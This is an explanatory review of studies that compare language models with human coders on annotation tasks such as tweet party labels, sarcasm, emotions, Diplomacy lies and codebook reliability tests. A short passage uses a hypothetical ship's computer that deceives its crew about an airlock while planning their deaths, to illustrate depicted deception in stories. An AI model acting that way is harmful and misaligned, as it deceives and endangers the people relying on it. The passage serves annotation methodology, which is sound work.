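GPT-4's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the word "experts" slightly overstates how well the human coders knew the subject. In an earlier version, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), the experts were two political scientists who did not work specifically on US politics. The later version describes its three experts as having deep knowledge of politics in general. Someone who had studied the 2020 Senate closely would probably have done better.

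The crowd workers were unusually good. Törnberg admitted only an elite group of workers and rejected anyone who failed a control question, such as one about a tweet that names its author's party. According to the earlier version of the paper, Törnberg also threw out work that was no more accurate than chance. In a trial run without strict checks, crowd workers had done no better than guessing.

In the earlier version, all coders guessed "Democrat" too often. The crowd workers leaned furthest, while GPT-4 and the experts did not differ significantly.

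Much of this task doesn't require inferring implied meaning, since a program that counts words does about as well as the average crowd worker. The tweets that Törnberg examined by hand are more informative. Both conventional classifiers mislabelled a tweet that called a Republican campaign event a "superspreader event", while GPT-4 labelled it correctly. Törnberg found no tweet that GPT-4 got wrong when the human coders agreed on the correct answer. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers wrongly thought a Democrat had written a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 answered "Republican" and, when Törnberg asked for a reason, mentioned the party's opposition to abortion.

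GPT-4 identified the party correctly but may still have misread the tweet, because the politician may only have wanted to mark the month. The data record each author's party but not what the author meant, so a coder can score well by knowing which topics go with which party. Törnberg accepts that GPT-4's explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

### Could GPT-4 have remembered the tweets?

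The tweets had been public for more than two years when OpenAI released GPT-4, and news sites often quote politicians' tweets next to their names, so some of the 500 were probably in the training data. Törnberg's main analysis doesn't test for this, but a supplement repeats the analysis with randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to check that GPT-4 does about as well on them.

A rough calculation suggests that memory can't explain the whole lead. Suppose GPT-4 reads tweets only as well as the experts' majority vote but also remembers the author's party for a share $r$ of them, whether they are easy or hard. Its accuracy would be

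$$r + 0.86\,(1 - r)$$

The model would reach 93.4% only if $r$ were 53%. It would be surprising if a model had memorised more than half of a random sample of politicians' tweets. Fewer would be enough if they happened to be the hard ones, but the model would still need to have memorised 37 tweets.

GPT-4 is more likely to have recognised a tweet's author than to have remembered the tweet. Törnberg mentions tweets that call for knowledge of the parties' positions on building a local airport in Oklahoma. Both of Oklahoma's senators in 2020 were Republicans, so a coder who recognises the state can infer the author's party without knowing those positions. People can do this too, but GPT-4 probably knows more senators.

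The score is also oddly high for a task that Törnberg describes as partly impossible, because a "significant share" of the messages, such as birthday wishes to staff, give almost no clue. If a share $u$ of the tweets gives no clue at all, a perfect reader can expect an accuracy of $1 - u/2$. An expected accuracy of 93.4% requires $u$ to be at most about 13%. If a fifth of the tweets were unguessable, a perfect reader could expect only 90%, and GPT-4 would have needed another source of information.

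Törnberg also ran GPT-4 on tweets from ten other countries, without human coders. It beat the conventional classifiers in every country, though not always by a significant margin. Its accuracy was highest in the United States, which could reflect memorisation or the fact that guessing is easier in a two-party system. It was more accurate for Turkey and Poland than for the United Kingdom, which is hard to explain if the model was mostly recalling English text. Tweets posted after a model's training data ended would make a cleaner test.

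### Sarcasm as its author reports it

A party label is only loosely connected to what a tweet means. Asking the person who wrote the tweet gives much better evidence. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had posted. Users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the sarcastic tweet without it. A linguist then discarded tweets with unclear explanations, which left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets.

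Three crowd workers then labelled tweets from the test set. Oprea and Magdy matched the workers on country and gender, because both affect how people understand sarcasm. Even so, kappa between pairs of workers was only 0.36 to 0.39. The majority vote compared with the authors' own labels as follows:

| | Workers said sarcastic | Workers said sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
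| Author meant it sincerely | 50 | 322 |

The workers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they flagged as sarcastic were sincere, giving an F1 of 0.62. Their accuracy was 83%, only two points higher than labelling every tweet sincere would score. The best classifier in the study had an F1 of 0.36, although it had reached 0.87 on a dataset that used hashtags such as #sarcasm as labels.

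Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers should not trust third-party labels for sarcasm. That is right if the researcher wants the author's intention, but even a skilled stranger couldn't work out some of these intentions from the tweet alone. For example, one user thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had accused them of lying about a flight.

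Hashtags and similar markers also come from the author, and they are much cheaper to collect. Unfortunately, they select for an unusual kind of sarcasm. None of the sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm had a sarcasm hashtag. In an older dataset whose coders read tweets with the hashtags removed, the coders judged 58% of the tagged tweets to be sincere. An author may add the tag precisely because the words alone don't convey the sarcasm. (Others use it to talk about sarcasm.)

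*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes Reddit comments whose authors marked sarcasm with "/s". Many such comments make sense only next to a linked image or article. To avoid these, the collection uses only comments with at least 100 characters and a reply, which left 679 of 64,666.

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on six sarcasm datasets, including a later version of iSarcasm. GPT-4 Turbo did better than RoBERTa, a small model trained on each dataset, on online debates (an F1 of 78.7 against 69.9) and on one set of hand-labelled tweets (76.5 against 72.0). It did worse than RoBERTa on the tweets labelled by their own authors.

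The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking the author, so it doesn't establish that the models recognise what readers perceive but miss what authors intend. GPT-4 Turbo also fell short on another dataset, which third parties had labelled. Only 14% and 16% of the texts in these two weak datasets are sarcastic, compared with about half in the two where it did well, and a rare label lowers F1 just as it lowers kappa.

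Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, report that their models were almost perfect on synthetic sarcasm but no better than chance on real human speech. They attribute the gap to the models having picked up statistical quirks of machine-written text instead of the sarcasm. This is a good reason to be careful with scores like the 99.8% on ContentBench, because models produced both its posts and its consensus labels. But the chance-level result can't hold for human text in general, given GPT-4 Turbo's results on debates two years earlier.

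### Emotions in people's own posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same design for emotions. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their own posts expressed. Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled screenshots of the posts. Three of the six people shared the post's author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

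| Coders (majority vote) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These averages over the emotions are all low. The models' advantage comes entirely from recall, since their labels were correct no more often than those of people similar to the author. Majority voting may explain part of this advantage. With so many emotions to choose from, three people can each pick a different one, so that none gets a majority. The models agreed with each other more, so more of their labels would have won a majority.

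The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy must have a limit, though, because a post often doesn't contain enough information to work out what its author would report.

### Lies that the speaker recorded

In Diplomacy, a board game about war between European powers, players negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. Denis Peskov and colleagues published a dataset in 2020 in which the players themselves marked their lies. It contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, and according to *PU-Lie* (2025) about 4.5% of the messages are lies. The recipients also recorded whether they believed each message, so the dataset covers both the sender's intent and the recipient's perception. Peskov and colleagues found that a classifier with access to the conversation and the balance of power could predict lies nearly as well as the players.

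The lies are hard to spot because the players wrote them to be believed. In one, Italy assures another player that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". In a worked example from *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a study of lie detection by language models, France tells England that Germany has been urging France to attack. According to the accompanying commentary, this is a lie because France was the one who wanted to attack. But England replies that Germany had also been pushing for an attack on France, which makes the story more believable. A reader who has only the conversation would be unlikely to detect the lie.

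A coder's flags are also less reliable when lies are rare. Suppose a coder catches half of all lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages. If 4.5% of messages are lies, only 19% of the coder's flags will be correct. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), another study of the same games, evaluates its method on 1,000 messages with 80 lies. At that 8% rate, 30% of the same coder's flags would be correct.

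Even a player's own record doesn't cover everything one might call deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) separates lies from broken commitments and from deception in general. A player who promises support and later changes their mind has broken a commitment without lying. Some top players deceive others on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, and a record of lies would miss this deception.

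### Intended, perceived and depicted meaning

Oprea and Magdy call a tweet's sarcasm "intended" if the author considers the tweet sarcastic and "perceived" if a reader does. They also draw this distinction in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019). Stories need a further category, depicted meaning, which is what the text shows a character meaning or wanting. For example, a novelist can write about an ambassador who lies without lying to the reader, and readers who finish the book know that the ambassador lied.

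What a text depicts, what a reader perceives and what the author intended can differ within a single story. Suppose a ship's computer tells the crew that the airlock is safe, and on the last page the captain finds a log in which the computer planned their deaths. The text depicts deception, but a reader who stopped halfway would perceive an honest computer, and the author may have intended the story as a satire on corporate safety announcements, with no interest in AI.

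A depiction label should record what the text depicts, because a model is trained on the document's words and not on the author's private intentions. If the author says in an interview that a fictional computer was secretly loyal, the document hasn't changed. Readers' perceptions are evidence of what a text depicts, and in practice coders have little else to go on, but a reader can miss something that is plainly there.

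Detecting a real lie is a different task from recognising a portrayed one. The evidence that exposes a real lie is usually outside the message, and the liar tries to keep it there. A storyteller normally wants the audience to find out, so the narrator can report what a computer was thinking, another character can discover its log, or the plot can make the motive obvious. Poor results on Diplomacy messages are therefore weak evidence that models would fail at labelling depictions.

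*UNIDECOR* (2023), a collection of deception datasets, includes 753 humorous stories, two thirds of them invented, from a radio game in which the audience has to guess which are true. The labels record whether the author is telling the truth, which is separate from what the story depicts, since a true story can be about a fraud.

Depicted intent can still be hard to recognise, as in the television dialogue of MUStARD++, where the sarcasm belongs to the characters. GPT-4o scored 67.5% from the words alone, but in *SarcasmMiner* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model that received the audio and video had an accuracy of only 67%, and a smaller model reached 70% after training on the task. Stronger models are available and may gain more from the recordings. Prose fiction should often be easier, because a narrator can state what a character is thinking.

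A story can also leave open whether the computer lied. If the captain never finds the log, the coder has only the computer's assurance and whatever happens next, much like a Diplomacy player. Cutting a long novel into passages and labelling each one separately can create the same problem, because the lie and its discovery may end up in different passages. Recognising irony matters even when the coder is not labelling the author's intention, because a coder who takes a satirical announcement that "our AI would never deceive you" at face value will mislabel the depiction.

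Labels for depicted intent can't be checked against an independent record, as labels for a senator's party can. The closest equivalent is the instructions researchers use to generate synthetic documents about AI, which specify what each document should show. But someone still has to read each document to find out whether it follows them.

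## Panels in which people and models apply the same codebook

Most texts that social scientists code have no independent record of the right label. Researchers can still test models on these texts without treating anyone's labels as correct. They give several people and several models the same texts and codebook, then check whether models agree with people as closely as people agree with each other.

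The logic is easiest to see for a yes-or-no label that applies to half of the texts. Suppose that each text has a best reading and that coders depart from it at random, people on a share $e_h$ of texts and the model on a share $e_m$. The expected kappa between two people, and between the model and a person, is then

$$\kappa_{hh} = (1 - 2e_h)^2, \qquad \kappa_{mh} = (1 - 2e_h)(1 - 2e_m)$$

If coders' errors are independent, a model that errs as often as a person will agree with people as often as they agree with each other. A model that errs less often will agree with people more than they agree with each other. Researchers can therefore learn which coder is better without knowing which labels are wrong.

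### Fourteen political science studies, coded again

Nakamura and colleagues used this design on 13 articles from three leading political science journals. They added a study of how states present climate change as a security threat at the United Nations, because they expected models to struggle with such a specialised concept. From each study they took one concept and a random sample of 100 texts. The coders were the three doctoral students who wrote the paper and 13 models, from Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The team also recruited 165 crowd workers to code 20 texts each.

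Few of the original studies had published their codebooks, so the team reconstructed them from the articles. GPT-5.5 drafted a definition of at most ten words, and rules of at most ten words each for "yes", "no" and borderline cases. The students then checked and corrected the drafts against the articles.

| Concept | Texts | Alpha between students | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 0.87 | 99% |
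| Taxes | Survey answers on the costs of climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | Summaries of European Parliament bills | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | UN speeches | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters about guns | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.39 | 89% |
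| Fund allocation | Speeches in Indian village assemblies | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US presidents in Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

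The top and bottom rows show how much agreement depends on the coding rule. Coders labelling campaign messages had to decide whether a text of at most 140 characters criticised the opponent. The students labelling speeches for emotive rhetoric agreed no more often than they would have by chance. They had to decide whether a speech used emotionally charged words to evoke feelings, which most political speeches do to some degree, and the codebook set no threshold. It described borderline cases as strong language without a clear emotional appeal, but didn't say how to label them.

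Alpha is not always lower for more latent concepts. The students agreed much less on enforcement of smoking bans, which is fairly concrete, than on moral rhetoric. A newspaper paragraph can mention a ban, a fine and an angry bar owner, and coders have to judge whether enforcement is central enough to count.

### Models against the human benchmark

Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into seven with a human alpha above 0.4 and seven below. In the upper group, alpha averaged 0.61 between students and 0.47 to 0.64 for models paired with students. In the lower group, it averaged 0.28 between students and 0.29 to 0.44 for models paired with students. These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, which did worse.

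Twelve of the 13 models reached the human benchmark in the lower group, but not all of them did in the upper group. Part of this difference is probably an artefact of the split. The team sorted the studies by the same human alphas that serve as the benchmark, and an alpha from 100 texts is noisy. The upper group will therefore include some studies on which the students agreed unusually well by chance, and the lower group some on which they agreed unusually poorly. This makes the benchmark a little too hard to reach in the upper group and too easy in the lower one. Across all 14 studies, the students' alpha averaged 0.45.

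The formulas above also imply that a perfect coder would have a kappa of only $\sqrt{\kappa_{hh}}$ with each person, because the person's own errors would still cause disagreements. With the students' averages, this ceiling is about 0.78 in the upper group and 0.53 in the lower. These estimates are rough because most of the labels were far from balanced, but they suggest that the best models, at 0.64 and 0.44, had some room to improve, and that even a much stronger model couldn't score close to 1 on these tasks.

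### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Models and people evidently find many of the same texts hard, which would not happen if coders erred at random. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by setting aside one student's labels at a time. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't, then checked how often each model matched the student they had set aside. In the upper group, models matched that student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the lower group, the figures were 81% and 65%.

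The models also disagreed with each other more on these texts. The team measured this disagreement with Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the students were unanimous and about 0.25 on texts where they were split.

An average of 0.25 is still low. A text scores 0.26 when two of the 13 models dissent. The same average could also arise if the models split evenly on half of the texts that divided the students and agreed completely on the other half. Either way, the models agreed with each other fairly often where the students did not. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts a person should review. This uses a reviewer's time better than picking texts at random, but it will miss texts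 that divide only people and those that all the models misread in the same way.

Disagreement among coders is also not quite enough to call these texts ambiguous. Coders can disagree because the codebook supports both answers, or because the one right answer is easy to miss. For example, several coders might overlook the only sentence in a long speech that links drought to civil war, and all of them would change their label if someone pointed it out.

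Experts should miss less, so their labels help distinguish between the two explanations. Nakamura and colleagues recruited two specialists for the UN speeches and three for the World Bank loan conditions. Each specialist coded the ten texts the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

| Pair of coders | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
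| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| Expert and student | 90% | 56% |
| Expert and model | 90% | 56% |
| Student and model | 96% | 58% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The team chose the texts by how much the models disagreed, which guaranteed a drop in the models' agreement but not in the experts'. On a yes-or-no question, two people tossing coins would match half of the time, so experts who match 60% of the time agree only slightly more often than chance. With five experts and 20 texts in each column, the exact figures could easily be off by several points, but a drop of 33 points is hard to explain that way.

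This makes oversight a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the concepts themselves are hopelessly vague. The experts used the same ten-word rules as everyone else, and they might have agreed much better under a codebook of their own.

### Crowd workers

The team assigned each of the 165 crowd workers to one study, or to a revised codebook for the study of Cold War advice, an average of about 11 people per task. Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, was 14 percentage points higher on texts where the models had disagreed than on texts where they had agreed, and 10 points higher where the students had split than where they had been unanimous.

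The crowd workers agreed with the students consistently less often than the models did. On the easy UN and World Bank texts, a crowd worker matched a student 66% of the time and a model 96%. In these two studies, the crowd workers matched each other slightly more often on the hard texts than on the easy ones, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from inattention rather than from the texts. These disagreements occurred even though the team had used several data-quality checks and had blocked copying and pasting to stop workers from handing the job to a chatbot.

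Gilardi and colleagues' early result, that models beat crowd workers, therefore holds up in a design that doesn't treat researchers' labels as the truth.

### Rewriting one codebook

If vague rules cause disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with a new codebook for the Cold War task, in which coders decide whether a piece of advice is mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. The original codebook included a warning that a passage mixing the two "may be hard to code", which was accurate but didn't help coders decide. The new one had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed passages.

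The three students and 13 models then coded the same 100 texts again. Alpha between the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow longer instructions. Both are small models from 2024, so current models are unlikely to have this problem.

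The second time, the students had already seen the texts, and one of the team had written the new rules. Either could have raised the students' agreement with each other. Neither applied to the models, so the improvement in the models' agreement with the students is better evidence that the codebook itself helped. But this is only one task, with a lot of room for improvement.

The new codebook doesn't seem to have replaced the concept with something easier to code, which can also raise agreement. The students who used it disagreed with the original study's human labels about as often as they disagreed with each other.

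But clarifying a rule sometimes means deciding what the concept covers. The team also rewrote the codebook for climate security, but doesn't report how much this changed agreement. The short version treated talk of "existential harm" from rising seas as a borderline case unless it involved security institutions. The long version counts such talk as securitization if it presents a direct threat and calls for urgent action. Coders will find the long version easier to apply, but it would not measure securitization as understood by a researcher who thinks only war and conflict are security matters.

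### How far the equivalence goes

Nakamura and colleagues call people and models "observationally equivalent" and conclude that there is little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. They found that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and that both struggle with the same texts. This evidence is weaker than "observationally equivalent" suggests, because coders with the same agreement scores can make very different mistakes.

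Suppose three people each mislabel a random 10% of documents. Two of them will match on 82%. Now suppose a model labels everything correctly except satire, which makes up 10% of the documents and which it always gets wrong. The model will also match each person on 82%. But a majority vote of the three people would be wrong on only about 3% of documents, scattered across the collection, so a researcher who cared about satire would not find the people and the model equivalent. Comparing clear and ambiguous texts could reveal the problem, since the model would often contradict people who agreed with each other, but an average over many kinds of text might hide it.

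The human benchmark was also lower than it could have been, because the students skipped practice and discussion so that they would have no more information than the models. This design is sensible for learning how coders respond to written rules, but it is the wrong comparison for a researcher choosing between a model and a trained team. In Kunjar and colleagues' mpox study, the human coders outperformed the best model only after they had discussed their differences. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared models with trained expert coders.

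Three of the studies came with human labels for the same concept, which were used to check whether the students were unusually poor coders. The students did not disagree with the original labels significantly more often than with each other in any of the three.

The reconstructed codebooks could have favoured the models too. GPT-5.5 helped to write rules that it then applied, and very short rules leave coders to rely on the ordinary meanings of words, which models handle well. To check this, the students and models coded 100 texts from each of three further studies, using detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. Two of these tasks had more than two categories, so the check also went beyond the yes-or-no questions used in all the main tasks.

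- For sorting sentences from British manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, alpha was 0.45 between the six original coders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.44 with them.
- For nostalgia in European manifestos, alpha was 0.56 between the four original coders, 0.54 for GPT-5.5 and 0.57 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.
- For sorting political violence in Pakistan into 12 types, GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 with the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, while the students managed only 0.46.

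The first two results are a strong reply, and nostalgia is a latent concept. The third is less relevant to implied meaning because the texts were summaries of newspaper reports written by the original coders. A coder who has decided that an event was an assassination will probably write a summary that makes this obvious.

None of this shows that the labels are valid. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human coding has long counted as evidence of validity, so a model that behaves like human coders has some of the same support. This is reasonable where the human labels are themselves trustworthy. Agreement with the students is therefore some evidence of validity for negative campaigning, but none for emotive rhetoric, where the students didn't agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of estimates, rather than forcing a label, for texts that stay ambiguous under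 a good codebook.

### Ratings of sentiment, emotion and sarcasm

*Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger human panel. Thirty-three people, most of them academics with PhDs, rated 100 short sentences on five-point scales, with 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. In August 2024, seven models rated the same sentences three times. GPT-4o also rated them under a second prompt.

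| | Alpha between people | Alpha between models | People's average rating | Models' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The models agreed with each other at least as closely as people did on all four. This is partly because five of the eight variants came from OpenAI's GPT family, and related models are likely to give similar ratings whether or not the ratings are right.

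Bojić and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that models can replicate human analysis of sentiment and political leaning, because they compare people with models only by average rating, not sentence by sentence. Someone who rated every sentence 3 without reading it would have come within 0.2 of the human average on both scales. The conclusion about sentiment is very likely true anyway, since sentences like "I absolutely love this place!" are easy to rate, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison would have been a better test for political leaning.

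The low alphas for sarcasm show that it is hard to grade on a scale, but they are weaker evidence of how well people or models can spot it. Bojić and colleagues read them as a sign that both groups find sarcasm hard. However, the question was how sarcastic each sentence was, and two people can agree that "Oh great, another meeting" is sarcastic while one gives it a 3 and the other a 5. The ratings were also bunched together, which lowers alpha. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave nearly every sentence a 4. Some sentences were hard to judge without context, such as "You've really outdone yourself this time", which could be sincere praise.

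### The alternative annotator test

Neither study specifies how far a model can fall short of people and still be good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three people to label the same documents, usually 50 to 100.

This method leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model represent the rest. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have each labelled 100 documents yes or no.

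1. Set Ana aside. For each document, work out what share of the other two people the model matches, and what share Ana matches.
2. Count the documents on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin, $\varepsilon$, which allows for the model being cheaper.
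4. Repeat for Ben and Cleo, and correct for having run three tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ben and Cleo disagree on 20 documents. Ana and the model each match exactly one of them on every such document, so all 20 are ties. Ben and Cleo agree on the other 80. Ana and the model both match them on 64 of these and both contradict them on 2, which adds 66 ties. Only the model matches them on 5 documents, and only Ana does on 9. The model does at least as well as Ana on 91 documents (86 ties and 5 wins), and Ana does at least as well as the model on 95 (86 ties and 9 wins). As shares of the 100 documents, these are $\rho^f = 0.91$ and $\rho^h = 0.95$.

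The test statistic compares the gap between them with the margin. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the document-by-document differences, about 0.374:

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.15}{0.374/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.9$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the model wins against Ana even though she did slightly better. Suppose the p-values for Ben and Cleo are 0.012 and 0.30. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which compares the three p-values, in ascending order, with thresholds of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model wins against Ana and Ben but not Cleo, so it passes with a winning rate of two thirds.

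The result depends heavily on the margin. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, the p-value for Ana would have been about 0.06 and the model would have lost to her. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more to replace. Better coders are also harder to beat, which is another reason to give a model more leeway against them. When they varied the margin, the models they examined failed on almost every dataset at margins below 0.05 and passed on almost every one at margins above 0.3.

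They ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. In the dataset on framing, four people answered 22 yes-or-no questions about news articles on climate change. Unlike Nakamura and colleagues' students, these coders had backgrounds in social and political science and extensive training. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57. Five of the six models passed with a margin of 0.15, and four of them, including GPT-4o, won against all four people.

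This is the best evidence so far that models can stand in for trained coders on a latent concept. But the test pooled the 22 framing questions, so passing it doesn't mean that models would pass on each question. In other datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that models passed on some aspects of a task and failed on others.

When a label is rare, a model can pass the basic version of the test without finding a single true case. Suppose five of 100 documents are true cases, three people label every document correctly, and a model always answers "no". The model does worse than each person on only five documents, so the gap is 0.05. With a margin of 0.15, $t$ is about −4.6 and the model passes comfortably. Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw and correct it by weighting each document by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The five true cases then count for as much as the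 other 95 documents, so the model's share drops to 0.5 and it fails. But the weighting also reduces the effective sample to about 19 documents, so anyone testing a model on a rare label needs far more true cases than a random sample of 100 would contain.

### When people barely agree

The original test needs the same people to label every document, which crowd workers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of documents with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label and recalculates alpha. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within a set margin of the human alpha, by default a tenth of the disagreement between people. If the human alpha is 0.60, it may fall by up to 0.04.

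With this rule, the margin grows as people agree less. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass once the human alpha was below 0.1, so they advise against running the test when alpha is below 0.2. The students' agreement on emotive rhetoric falls short of that threshold, and their agreement on smoking ban enforcement only just meets it.

One of their datasets, texts that people had labelled for irony, has a human alpha of 0.20, right at the limit. Replacing one person with a Gemini, GPT or Qwen model left alpha between 0.19 and 0.24. With two small Llama models, it fell almost to zero. The better models were evidently picking up what little the people agreed on.

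Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 35% of cases with the default prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20. In a set of photographs with independently known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore seems valid, at least for pictures.

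Models do not always agree with people where people agree with each other. In two text datasets, people shared a reading that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model from 2026, did not pick up from its instructions. On the dataset about loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one person with the model cut it to 0.57. Two of the three pairs of coders then included the model, so its alpha with each person must have been only about 0.4. On the dataset about persuasion, the same replacement cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

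Neither test can detect an error that people and models share. If they all take a satirical article at face value, they will agree perfectly, and the model will pass.

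## Tests that vary the prompt, the model or the codebook

A coder can agree well with others while relying on the wrong cue, such as a word that usually goes with the concept. Experiments can reveal this when agreement scores can't. If a researcher rewords the instructions without changing the rule and the labels change, the model is responding to the wording. If the researcher changes the rule and the labels stay the same, the model may not be using the rule.

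### Rewording the instructions

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) measured how much labels depend on the prompt's phrasing. For each of two tasks, Liu took a standard prompt and wrote 20 versions that asked for the same thing, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024, labelled every item under every version at temperature zero. For each pair of prompts, Liu then calculated the share of items that the model labelled the same way, which Liu calls inter-prompt reliability.

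In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a place. GPT-4o mini gave a question the same label under two prompts only 71% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 55% with the worst prompt and 81% with the best. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts look interchangeable. The worst includes the phrase "what kind of answer are they expecting", and the best includes "the type of answer the question is expecting". Both list six category names without defining them, which left the boundary between "entity" and "description" up to the model. Defining the categories might have made the labels less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

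In the other task, the models rated 1,200 statements on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Liu concludes that labels are more stable when a task draws on factual knowledge, because GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the fact-checkers' ratings stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 under all 20 prompts. But near misses score highly on this measure. The sample had equal numbers of statements at each level, so if the levels are evenly spaced, giving every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70. The individual labels were not stable. The models gave a statement exactly the same rating under two prompts only 46% to 71% of the time, which is no better than GPT-4o mini's average on the questions.

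Liu's remedy was to run several prompts and take the majority label. For GPT-4o mini on the questions, agreement rose from 71% between single prompts to about 95% between groups of ten. Some of this increase may come from overlap between the groups. If Liu drew them at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average. Accuracy rose by only about 9%. As Liu also notes, voting removes errors that occur under a minority of prompts, but if the model misreads a question under most prompts, voting makes the error more consistent.

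The order of the categories can matter as much as the wording. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters label news reports by what one political actor did to another. Reversing the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook changed 21% of the labels. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in labels.

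### Definitions and label names

Researchers often give ordinary words a special meaning. One protest dataset counts rallies in support of a person, while another excludes them. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, asked whether models apply the definition they receive or fall back on what the word usually means. They proposed seven tests, and three of these address the question directly:

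- **Generic labels.** Replace each category name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1". A model that uses the definitions should do about as well as before.
- **Swapped labels.** Attach each category name to a different category's definition. If the definition of a riot now appears under the name "assassination", the correct label for a riot is "assassination".
- **Exclusion rule.** Add a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both are present.

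Halterman and Keith ran these three tests on Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using reports of political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse with generic or swapped labels and did poorly on the exclusion rule. In one comparison, Mistral scored slightly higher when the prompt gave category names without definitions. In a task on party manifestos, Mistral labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

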